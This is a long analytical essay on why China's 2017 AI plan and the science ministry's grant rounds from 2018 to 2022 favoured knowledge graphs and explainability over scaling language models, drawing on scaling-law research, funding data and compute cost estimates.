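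Three of the four hits are abilities that planners wanted machines to have, and it didn't take much foresight to want a machine that could write and converse. The three misses mostly concern how to build such abilities, and all three would make a machine's language or knowledge explicit. The State Council asked for explainability and strong generalisation in a single phrase about advanced machine learning, and Pan had paired them in the same way the year before. The AI 2.0 scientists expected explicit knowledge to produce both. Pretraining produced generality without explainability, and the scientists had little reason, given their theory, to look for that combination.

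### Why a hunger for data looked like a flaw

Pan complained in 2016 that deep models are "hard to explain and generalize", which was accurate at the time. The best-known image classifier, from 2012, had learned from about 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and adding a category meant labelling more pictures. AlphaGo, the program that played Lee Sedol at Go, was also limited to its one task and could not play chess.

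Pan also cites a 2014 article by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues about Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches. In early 2013 its estimate of flu-related visits to doctors was about twice the official American figure. Google had a vast amount of data, but the patterns in it still produced a wrong estimate. Lazer and colleagues called the underlying mistake "big data hubris", and Pan took from them the remedy of combining several sources of information and analysing them intelligently.

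The intended uses made explanations even more valuable. China's State Council wanted AI to help courts collect evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents, and to help hospitals interpret scans. It also wanted tests of AI systems to cover explainability. A defendant has a strong claim to know why a machine flagged a piece of evidence, and being told that a neural network computed the result doesn't adequately explain it.

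People outside Pan's circle also held this view. *Knowledge Engineering with Big Data (BigKE)* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the science ministry had been funding a project on this subject since July 2016. Two years after the plan's scientists set out their case, *Developing artificial intelligence with a down-to-earth approach* (Guo, 2019) still described the basic methods of machine learning as relatively simple and rough, and recommended supporting them with knowledge as well as data.

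So the diagnosis was sound, but it affected how researchers measured progress. If a network's need for data is a defect, then success means reaching the same accuracy with less data, and a network that uses a hundred times more seems worse even if it can do new things. Larger networks also do worse on explainability, since one with ten times the parameters is usually harder to inspect. By both measures GPT-3 was a bad design. Researchers who held to them would have had little reason to build it, and so little chance to find out what it could do. The same logic appears in the AI megaproject's guidelines for 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, which describe dependence on many labelled samples as an inherent limitation of neural networks and call for methods that need roughly a tenth as many.

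Labelled data is expensive because people have to make the labels, while raw text is cheap. People who complained about data-hungry networks did not distinguish between the two. Pretraining used a lot of raw text to reduce the number of labels needed for each task, so someone who wanted fewer labels had a good reason to want much more raw text.

Critics who said these methods needed a lot of data were right about the quantities. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 225 billion English words. A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 4,000 years to read them. People learn language from far less, and a better method may exist. But developers could make progress without finding it, because the text was available and computers could process it.

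### The same view in 2020

By 2020 there was much more evidence, but Pan's position had changed little. The two-page article *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence* (Pan, 2020) divides the knowledge in AI 2.0 into three forms. Verbal knowledge goes into knowledge graphs, where its structure is explicit and software can reason over it. "Visual knowledge" consists of three-dimensional models and animations that record an object's shape and movement. The third form is held in deep neural networks, which classify and recognize images, video and audio but are hard to interpret.

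Pan's list of things that neural networks are suited to omits text. The omission was defensible in 2016, but BERT, a deep neural network trained on raw text, had made it out of date by 2020. Pan calls the three forms complementary and wants systems to use them together, so he was not ruling out neural networks for language. Still, his scheme assigns language to the graph by default, and a researcher who followed it would have wrongly looked to the graph for progress in language.

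His example of learning from small samples is a system that has a three-dimensional model of a cat but few pictures of tigers. The knowledge graph records that cats and tigers belong to the same family, so the system infers that they have similar shapes and movements. It adapts the cat model into a tiger, then generates pictures of tigers from many angles to train a neural network. This clever method uses all three forms of knowledge and needs little data, but someone must first build the graph and the cat model. GPT-3 reached a similar goal in language in almost the opposite way. It could learn a new task from a few examples because it had already trained on so much text about other things.

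Pan had a separate argument for visual knowledge, which he dates to 1991. He holds that many statements in words can't be derived from other words and have to come from mental images. Judging whether a sofa will fit through a door supports his view, since most people would picture it. This is a serious objection to learning from text alone, but a weaker argument for knowledge graphs, which consist of words and symbols and so have the same limitation.

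In June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3, Wu Fei, Pan and other Chinese AI researchers published their account of the plan in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), they described the plan's focus as transforming big data into structured knowledge and supporting human decisions, almost exactly the formula of January 2017. Synced's summary mentions conversation as a way to operate connected devices. It lists as obstacles a shortage of talent, an immature AI ecosystem and unsolved ethical questions, but does not mention compute or a gap in large language models.

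The journal must have accepted the article before or just as OpenAI announced GPT-3, so it would be unfair to fault the article for not taking that model into account. But GPT-2 had been public for more than a year and BERT for longer, and both were reasons to doubt that structured knowledge had to come first. Wu Fei and Pan kept to the idea for some time. In May 2022, they and three colleagues submitted *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Based on Data-driven and Knowledge-guided Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that combine learning from data with guidance from explicit knowledge. The journal issue containing it came out in July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT.

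## What was known about scaling when the plan was written

Pan and his colleagues saw neural networks' need for large amounts of data as a defect. But by the time the State Council completed the plan, several American teams had published results that supported the view that a network that keeps improving with more data is worth investing in when data is cheap. The plan's scientists could have read most of this work, though it is much easier now to tell which parts mattered.

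### Results in print by July 2017

Google researchers had built a language model with more than 100 billion parameters six months before the plan came out. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described a "mixture of experts", which adds parameters without adding much calculation. The network contains thousands of small subnetworks, the experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each word. For an input $x$, the layer computes

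$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives it. Nearly all the weights are zero, so the computer can skip nearly all the experts.

Shazeer and colleagues judged their language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between (lower is better). On a standard collection of 829 million words of news, the gains tapered off once the experts held more than about a billion parameters. The team suspected that they needed more text, so they collected 100 billion words from Google News. Perplexity then kept falling up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39 per cent lower than for a baseline network that did about as much calculation per word, but it rose again at 137 billion. Their stated goal was still a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion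 words.

This model was less similar to GPT-3 than its parameter count suggests. It did about 8 million multiplications and additions per word, while GPT-3 does about 175 billion per token, over 20,000 times as many. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a model can do anything useful besides predicting words.

The best evidence on that point came from OpenAI in April 2017. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics processors (GPUs). They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not trained it to do this. A simple classifier that used the network's internal values scored 91.8 per cent on a standard test of sentences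 from film reviews, above the previous record of 90.2 per cent from a combination of 30 models. The classifier needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match some older systems.

The network needed hardly any labels, so this was close to a direct answer to Pan's complaint about deep learning. Pretraining on text was an older idea, which Radford and colleagues credit Dai and Le with proposing in 2015.

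But Radford and colleagues also reported a "capacity ceiling". On a large set of business reviews, multiplying the labelled examples by about 10,000 raised accuracy by only a little over 1 per cent. The final score was slightly below that of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. The network also did badly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures were related. Radford and colleagues thought that training only on product reviews was part of the problem. A reader could have concluded that predicting text teaches a network about one kind of text and little else, or that it was worth trying more varied text, as OpenAI did with books the following year.

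The transformer paper gave readers a reason to doubt the value of sheer size. With 213 million parameters, the larger transformer from Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on the English-to-German test. Shazeer's mixture-of-experts translator had 8.7 billion parameters and scored 26.0, with a similar amount of training compute by Vaswani's estimate. Someone who compared the two papers in July 2017 could reasonably have concluded that a good design was worth more than 40 times as many parameters. (Noam Shazeer co-wrote both.)

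Also in July 2017, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, asked why the standard image collection still held about a million labelled pictures after five years in which chips had become more powerful and networks larger. They trained on 300 million pictures, which software had labelled from web signals and user feedback. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. Performance still rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Larger networks benefited more. An earlier team's results had levelled off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues blamed this partly on that team's smaller networks. They trained their own networks for two months on 50 GPUs and stopped early for lack of time.

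This finding came too late to influence the plan's drafters, and it concerned images. Still, it showed that models could learn well enough from noisy automatic labels, which weakened the argument that progress required either careful human labelling or a way to learn from less data.

### Baidu measures a scaling law

The most important evidence came from a Chinese company, Baidu. In December 2017, five months after the plan, nine of its researchers published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). They used about 50 years of GPU time to test whether they could predict how much a network would gain from more data. For each task, they took a leading design and cut the training data into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. They then searched for the network size that did best on each subset.

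In all four fields they tested, error fell as a power of the amount of data:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{-\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is a constant for the task and design, and $\beta$ sets how fast the error falls. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, so researchers can measure it on small subsets and extend it to larger ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents the team measured.

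| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14% | about 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | about 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | about 9 times |

The measures of error differ between tasks, so the comparison is rough. Changing the network's design shifted the curve down but left its slope nearly unchanged. Two quite different recurrent networks, for example, had almost the same exponent when predicting words. A better design therefore reduced error once, while more data kept reducing it at the same rate. The best network size also grew predictably with the amount of data. For word prediction, it grew as roughly the 0.7 power of the amount of text.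 Hestness and colleagues presented scaling as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they thought often relied on "unreliable epiphany".

In hindsight these results strongly support large language models. But a planner who read them in early 2018 might well have decided to use the data for image and speech recognition, where ten times as much halved the error. Language gained the least from more data, and the team noted that language models would need far more of it to improve significantly.

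The largest subset for the word models held about 330 million words, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 225 billion, about 680 times as many. With an exponent of 0.066, that much more text would cut the error by about 35 per cent, though this is only a rough illustration because the vocabularies and tests differ. A reader in 2017 could not have inferred from that figure that the resulting model would be able to translate, answer questions and pick up new tasks from a few examples.

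### Where the team worked, and what became of the result

The researchers were at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. O'Reilly's conference biography *Joel Hestness* (2018) lists the lead author there, and a later paper by three of the nine has an address in Sunnyvale, California. So a Chinese company owned the result, but the people who understood it best worked in the United States, wrote in English and belonged to the same research community as staff at Google and OpenAI.

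Greg Diamos, one of the nine, describes the work in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*. While the lab was building a speech recogniser, his colleague Jesse Engel tried many settings and noticed a regular relation between accuracy, data and model size. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers, who tried for about a year to break the pattern and failed. This is a recollection, and Diamos misdates the paper to 2016. But if the testing did take about a year, the work was probably under way while officials in Beijing were drafting the plan.

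Dario Amodei had also worked in the group. According to Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, Amodei remembers noticing at Baidu in late 2014 that speech models improved with more data, more parameters and longer training. Diamos thinks Amodei grasped the implications better than most and carried them into GPT-2 at OpenAI. This account may give one person too much credit, but Amodei did co-author OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper.

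Baidu's team followed up its result in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), which estimated how much larger datasets and models would have to be to reach targets set by specialists. The estimates were 33 to 971 times as much data, and models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The forecast of model size was very good, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters a year later. But they assumed that language models would remain recurrent networks, and urged chip designers to add memory to suit them. They also calculated that training would take decades to centuries on existing systems, which must have made the idea look impractical to some readers.

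*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces work on scaling laws back to 1993, so Baidu's 2017 paper was not the first, although Diamos's biography for a trade fair, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, presents it that way. The paper offered no way to predict the error of a particular model, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out, but it tested the regularity across more fields and on a larger scale than anyone had before.

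The lab's result could have reached the planners through at least one person, Wang Haifeng of Baidu, who sat on the plan's advisory committee. It is unknown whether Wang ever raised it there.

### What ten times the compute buys

OpenAI measured the same kind of curve for transformers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They tracked the loss $L$, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. They found one power law for each ingredient, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

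$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the compute, spent in the best way. $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are constants that depend on details such as the vocabulary. They cancel out when one compares two budgets, so the effect of ten times the compute is

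$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$$

or a loss about 11 per cent lower. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, which means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 per cent ($e^{-3}$). With ten times the compute the loss is 2.67 and the probability about 7 per cent. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million times, and brings the probability to about 22 per cent.

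These returns are poor by most standards, but they were attractive because they were reliable. The curve held across about eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could train some small models, extend the curve and get a good estimate of a far more expensive model's loss before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues made one important mistake in how they advised developers to divide compute between model size and training text. They recommended spending most of any increase on a bigger model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as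 the earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

The rule of thumb from this work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $20N$ tokens takes about $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$ operations. By this rule, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier advice was biased because Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training instead of from finished runs. Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

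Chinchilla revised Kaplan's recommended balance between model size and training text, but it still showed loss falling predictably as compute grows. A government that had followed Kaplan's recommendation would have built models too big for the amount of text they were trained on, but it would have been investing in the right technology.

### What other forecasters expected of language systems

The American government did not anticipate large language models either, and its ideas about language research were much like China's. In October 2016, two months before Pan's paper appeared, the National Science and Technology Council (2016) published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan made collaboration between people and AI one of its seven strategies and discussed language processing mainly under that heading. The council wanted systems that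 could hold a conversation in real time and cope with noisy or accented speech, and it asked for more work on structured knowledge for language systems to use. It also supported long-term research on general-purpose AI, but did not propose training one very large network on raw text.

Machine learning researchers were more optimistic about what language systems would do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of those surveyed, 352 replied, and a few dozen respondents were asked about each milestone. The table gives their median forecast, in years from 2016, for when AI would reach it.

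| Milestone | Median years |
|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions with internet access, better than an expert | 7.2 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 9.6 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |
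| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 |

The first five forecast dates all fall before 2027, well within the period of the Chinese plan, and ChatGPT could make a fair attempt at most of those tasks by the end of 2022. As of 2026, the forecasts for mathematics look much too late. Grace and colleagues asked about each task separately, so the survey does not show whether anyone expected a single model trained on text to do most of them.

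Pan's 60-year forecast was more cautious than that of the typical survey respondent, and much more cautious than that of respondents educated in China. Respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China, many of whom may have been working abroad by the time of the survey, and 76 years among those who took it in the United States. Even so, many competent researchers agreed with Pan.

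### Could the planners have known?

It is hard to fault the plan's scientists for not predicting large language models. In July 2017 the Baidu curves were unpublished, OpenAI's sentiment result was narrow and reached a performance ceiling, and Google's largest network did worse than a network half its size. Researchers who had much of the evidence didn't draw the full conclusion either. Google staff wrote three of the four papers from the first seven months of 2017, yet OpenAI built GPT-3, and the Baidu team was still planning for recurrent networks in 2019.

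Hestness and colleagues could not explain the exponents they measured, so a planner would have had to trust that the trend would continue without knowing why. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first theory that could predict the data exponents of modern language models from the statistics of the text. Most of the evidence that better prediction brought so many other abilities came from the GPT models.

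The planners are easier to fault for leaving scaling out of a programme that funded many other things. Scaling was once a minority view. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Andrew Ng recalls that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in deep learning, advised against betting on it. Ng went on to start Google Brain and later led Baidu's AI research. By 2017 the view was fairly common among people who trained large networks. Shazeer and colleagues open their paper by calling scale central to deep learning's success, and the Baidu team describes the benefit of more data and bigger models as a widespread belief. An adviser who had asked a few practitioners what explained their results would probably have heard this.

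The idea was also cheap to test. OpenAI's sentiment experiment used four GPUs for a month. The Baidu paper's experiments used 50 GPU-years, or about 440,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than half a million dollars at an illustrative price of one dollar an hour. At that price, even if an official had given text prediction at scale only a one-in-twenty chance of becoming the main route to capable AI, it still deserved a grant or two, for instance to repeat the OpenAI experiment on varied Chinese text and see what the network learned. The plan already listed unsupervised learning as a problem to solve, so such a grant would not have required a change of policy.

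The 2017 agenda was a reasonable reading of the field in most respects, but it was too confident about what would drive progress. Limited evidence was a weaker excuse by the end of 2018, when officials choosing which projects to fund could read Baidu's scaling curves and the GPT and BERT papers.

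## How research grants and government demand followed the 2017 directions

The officials who chose projects for the AI megaproject kept funding the five directions even after the early evidence for scaling was public. In its 2018, 2020 and 2021 rounds, the science ministry offered almost 2 billion yuan (roughly 300 million US dollars) for 59 research tasks, none of them devoted to training large language models on raw text. It added such a task in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

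### How a direction became a grant

The State Council's plan named the directions, and an implementation plan for the megaproject set an overall goal and interim goals for 2020. For each funding round, experts drafted project guidelines that divided the overall goal into research tasks. The guidelines for 2018, 2020 and 2021 all open with the same statement, which commits the megaproject to sustained work on the five directions. Universities, institutes and companies applied for grants to carry out particular tasks, so a researcher with a different idea had to fit it into one of those listed.

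China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the 2021 application rules in a notice of 1 July, *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021). Applicants had at least 50 days to submit a proposal of about 3,000 Chinese characters, which a central government department, a province or another approved body had to endorse. Reviewers then chose three or four proposals for each project the ministry planned to fund. Those teams wrote a full application, which had to cover every target listed for its task, and defended it by video.

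Some of these rules made it harder to fund unusual research. If no more teams applied for a task than the ministry planned to support, the ministry dropped the task from that round and reconsidered it later. This prevented a lone applicant from winning by default, but often only one or two teams are capable of working on a new method. The ministry also barred anyone who had helped write the guidelines from applying. This was a sensible rule against self-dealing, but it may have given people who were eager to build large models a reason to stay out of the drafting.

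Project leaders in the 2021 round had to spend at least six months a year on the work and to have been born in 1961 or later. Pan, Li and Zheng, who had developed the ideas behind the directions, were all too old to lead a project.

A typical project was run by a consortium of up to ten institutions, had at most five subprojects, and lasted three to five years. Consortia had to find matching funds for applied tasks but not for theory tasks. In 2018, they needed at least one yuan for each yuan of state money for general technologies, and at least two for chips. The ministry raised the ratio for general technologies to two in 2020, and required four for two farming tasks in 2021. Matching funds add to the state's money and show whether anyone else will back a project, but requiring them also favours work that a company or local government already wants.

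### Four rounds of tasks

The ministry published a total for each round but no budget for individual tasks, so the averages below are simple division.

| Round | Tasks | State funding | Average per task | Task closest to a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 million yuan | 54 million yuan | A question-answering engine for specialised fields |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 million yuan | 25 million yuan | A "general language model" supported by knowledge graphs |
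| 2021 | 21 | 534 million yuan | 25 million yuan | Software that writes code together with programmers |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 million yuan | 30 million yuan | Foundation models with at least 100 billion parameters |

The link to the five directions is clearest in the 2018 round. Ten of the 16 tasks in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, plainly belong to one of the five. These ten include a theory of how crowds become collectively intelligent, machine learning with a person in the loop, and a cross-media knowledge graph on a scale of billions. The round also called for a question-answering engine, which had to turn data into knowledge and knowledge into services, and then match the average specialist in one or two fields.

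A team could have proposed pretraining even in 2018, because one theory task, on new neural network models, covered learning from unlabelled examples. But the ministry's stated aim for the task was to overcome limits such as the need for big data, so a proposal to use far more data would have fit poorly.

The ministry consulted on its drafts, but this mostly changed details. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, the consultation draft for 2018, has 17 tasks. The ministry dropped only one, a shared open-source platform with libraries of algorithms and models and a way to spread large jobs over many machines. It's hard to know whether the platform would have helped anyone build a language model, but it was the closest item in the draft to shared equipment for large-scale training. In 2020 the ministry kept all 22 tasks in the draft guidelines, but moved one on AI safety out of the theory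 section and adjusted some targets. For example, it cut the number of schools that had to use an automatic marking system from 100 to ten.

Four of the 22 tasks in the final 2020 guidelines centred on language: understanding text, translating speech and images between Chinese and other languages, marking exams, and running customer service. The task on understanding text comes close to describing GPT-3. The ministry wanted researchers to acquire knowledge from the vast amount of text on the internet, match human performance on at least five tasks in analysing and generating text, and supply a "general language model". But it prescribed a very different method, in which researchers would base their analysis on knowledge graphs and make the generated text explainable. Knowledge graphs appear in seven of the 22 tasks, including ones on finance, medicine and industry.

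The AI safety task in the same document shows roughly what counted as a big network. It required researchers to mathematically verify the behaviour of networks with at least a million parameters, and to test defences on networks with around 100 million. The larger BERT model, already two years old, had more than 300 million. The low figures are partly reasonable, since proving anything about a neural network is much harder than training it.

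Pretraining would have fitted best under an open-ended task on advanced machine learning. The ministry offered to fund up to ten projects for it, all led by researchers born in 1980 or later. They could choose topics from a list that included unsupervised and transfer learning. This was a good way to let younger scientists follow the evidence, but each project could involve only two institutions and had to share the task's budget with up to nine others.

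Starting in 2020, the ministry also attached detailed targets to every task. The customer service system had to respond correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and pass a Turing test in three fields. Targets like these work better when everyone knows what the finished product should do than for research like GPT-3, whose most important result was that one network could learn many tasks from examples in its input. It would have been difficult to set a percentage target for this ability before anyone had seen it in a model.

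By 2021, the theory section had shrunk to three tasks: causal reasoning, continual learning (acquiring new knowledge without losing the old) and complex dynamic systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* uses the phrase "multiple knowledge representation" (多重知识表达) in two of the three. Pan's 2020 article, in which he assigned language to knowledge graphs, has the same phrase as its title. The tasks evidently still reflected his ideas a month after a Beijing institute presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters.

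Most of the other 2021 tasks had nothing to do with language models. Applicants could design chips, trace the contacts of Covid patients, or diagnose diseases in 400 million chickens and 20 million pigs. One task did call for software that could write whole modules of code, with programmers accepting more than 40 per cent of its output. Large language models later became very good at this, but the ministry described the task as people and machines evolving software together.

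The 2021 round also included a chip for large-scale training. It had to perform 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, over two and a half times the peak of Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip at the time, and work in a cluster of at least 128 nodes. A 128-node cluster with eight of these chips in each node, running at 40 per cent of their peak, could have done the calculations to train GPT-3 in about 11 days. China's science ministry mainly had networks other than language models in mind, as the task description concentrates on graphs and on looking up entries in very large tables, which is typical of systems that recommend products or videos. Still, the ministry was willing to pay for large-scale computing in 2021, even though it had no language task that would use it.

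### The 2022 change

The May 2022 draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议*, already included the task on foundation models as number 3.3. Applicants had to support the training of models with at least 100 billion parameters, make training at least 100 times more efficient, and run it across 1,000 or more nodes with Chinese chips. A neighbouring task was to shrink models with over a trillion parameters by at least 90 per cent so that they could run on ordinary devices. In two years, the size of network that the ministry considered big had grown by a factor of 1,000 or more.

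The ministry kept task 3.3 in the final guidelines of 12 August 2022 and allowed up to eight projects of one year each. Applications closed on 30 September, according to Macau University of Science and Technology's *The MOST announces the application for the key Projects* (2022). ChatGPT came out two months later, so the ministry's change of mind cannot have been a reaction to it.

The new format also suited the subject better because eight short projects let the ministry try several approaches and drop the weak ones quickly. Most earlier tasks had one or two projects that ran for three to five years.

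This added to the old agenda more than it broke with it. The draft's description of task 3.3 also covers knowledge representation, "cognitive architecture" and explainability. Another programme, the National Natural Science Foundation's plan for explainable and general AI, kept the earlier diagnosis almost intact. Its 2022 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, lists deep learning's dependence on large amounts of data and compute as a problem and proposes combining learning with rules. Funding this work was reasonable, because large models are hard to explain. The earlier rounds were weak because nearly all the language projects they funded were of this kind.

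### What one grant could buy

Training GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. To see whether a 2021 grant could have paid for that, suppose a team rented A100 chips, which Chinese buyers could still import freely. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of this. The run then takes

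$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{312 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 700{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

or about a month on 1,000 chips. At an assumed price of 20 yuan (about three dollars) per chip-hour, it costs 14 million yuan.

The average 2021 task had a little over 25 million yuan, enough to pay for one run with about 11 million left over. This result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. The budget would still cover a run if the price rose to 36 yuan, although an inexperienced team that got only 20 per cent efficiency from its chips would need 28 million yuan, slightly more than the average task had. At the original price and efficiency, the whole 2021 round would have covered 38 runs.

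A single project usually had less than this. In 2021 the ministry allowed up to four projects for each theory task, and a quarter of the average budget would have paid for less than half a training run. If the 2022 foundation model task received that round's average budget and the ministry funded all eight projects, each had 3.7 million yuan, enough for about a quarter of a run. The grants could support research on training methods, but a team that wanted to train a full-sized model would have needed much more money from elsewhere.

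A research programme also costs more than one training run. Trial runs would add only about 14 per cent to the bill if they matched the seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which have about 25 billion parameters between them and trained on the same amount of text as the largest. Thirty researchers and engineers at an assumed 500,000 yuan a year each would cost 45 million yuan over three years, over three times as much as the run. The team would also need to collect and clean the text, get access to 1,000 connected chips for a month, and write software that keeps them busy.

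The larger difference was in funding after a success. At OpenAI, the results of each GPT model helped justify a bigger budget for the next. A team that had used its grant to match GPT-3 would have wanted perhaps ten times the compute for its next model, or 140 million yuan at the same price. The megaproject had no obvious way to provide this. Its budgets and targets were mostly fixed at the start, and the ministry planned to use midway reviews to decide on further support mainly for tasks where it had backed two rival projects.

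Even a modest grant could have covered a first experiment at a smaller scale, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving one out. It better explains why university teams on megaproject grants could not have matched the scale OpenAI eventually reached.

### The fields assigned to companies

The government influenced AI through demand as well as research grants, since companies also pay attention to what officials want to buy. The Carnegie Endowment describes the years after the plan as a time of heavy investment and light regulation, when central and local governments mobilised resources for AI. It traces this approach partly to China's success with 5G mobile networks, where state support had helped Huawei and ZTE.

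The comparison with 5G is imperfect because nobody in 2017 could have written a specification for general-purpose AI. Telecommunications companies agree on a technical standard and then compete to make and install the equipment, so a government can usefully order a lot of it. In AI, officials could specify narrower products, such as a camera that recognises faces or a car that stays in its lane.

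*Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, a 2018 industrial policy translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies 16 application areas with targets for 2020. They include drones, medical devices, smart manufacturing and cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions. Companies applied for government support to meet the targets.

The science ministry also picked a "national team" of companies and assigned each a field in which to build an open platform for other businesses to use. It named four companies in November 2017, when it also announced the plan's advisory committee. It added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more in August 2019, bringing the total to fifteen, which matches the number in the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence industry in China*.

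| Type of field | Companies and assignments |
|---|---|
| Images and video | SenseTime (vision), Megvii (image perception), Yitu (visual computing), Hikvision (video perception), Tencent (medical imaging) |
| Speech | iFlytek |
| Cities, transport and supply chains | Alibaba Cloud (city management), Baidu (driverless cars), JD (supply chains) |
| Finance, education and marketing | Ping An, TAL, MiningLamp |
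| Homes, security and basic technology | Xiaomi (smart homes), Qihoo 360 (security), Huawei (basic software and hardware) |

Of the fifteen fields, five concern images or video, one concerns speech, and none concerns text. The ministry made Baidu responsible for driverless cars, even though the company had China's leading search engine, some of the country's best language researchers and the scaling results of 2017. The assignments did not stop Baidu from working on language or give any company a monopoly on its field, but Baidu's assignment does show which of its strengths officials thought the country needed most.

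### What police contracts did for face recognition

Contracts with the police gave computer vision companies data as well as revenue. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied this effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). A company that supplies face recognition to a police force may get access to the force's surveillance video. It can train its software on the video, then reuse what the software has learned in a product for shops or banks.

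The economists matched Chinese face-recognition companies with their contracts from public security agencies and looked at how much software each company developed before and after. They compared contracts by how much video the agency could collect, rather than comparing companies with and without contracts, because any large contract brings money and connections. Companies whose contracts came with a lot of data later developed substantially more commercial software than those whose contracts came with little.

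This is strong evidence that the state's demand helped face recognition in ways beyond the money it spent. Language model developers could not expect a similar benefit, because government documents add little to the text already online, whereas a city's police hold an enormous amount of video that nobody else has. An AI company seeking government customers in 2018 therefore had an extra reason to choose vision.

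It is much harder to show that this drew talent away from work on language. Beraja and colleagues compare vision companies with one another, so their results do not show what the engineers would otherwise have done. Finding out would require career records or data on pay in the two fields. There was probably some effect, because graduates tend to go where companies are hiring, and in those years China's best-known AI start-ups sold computer vision.

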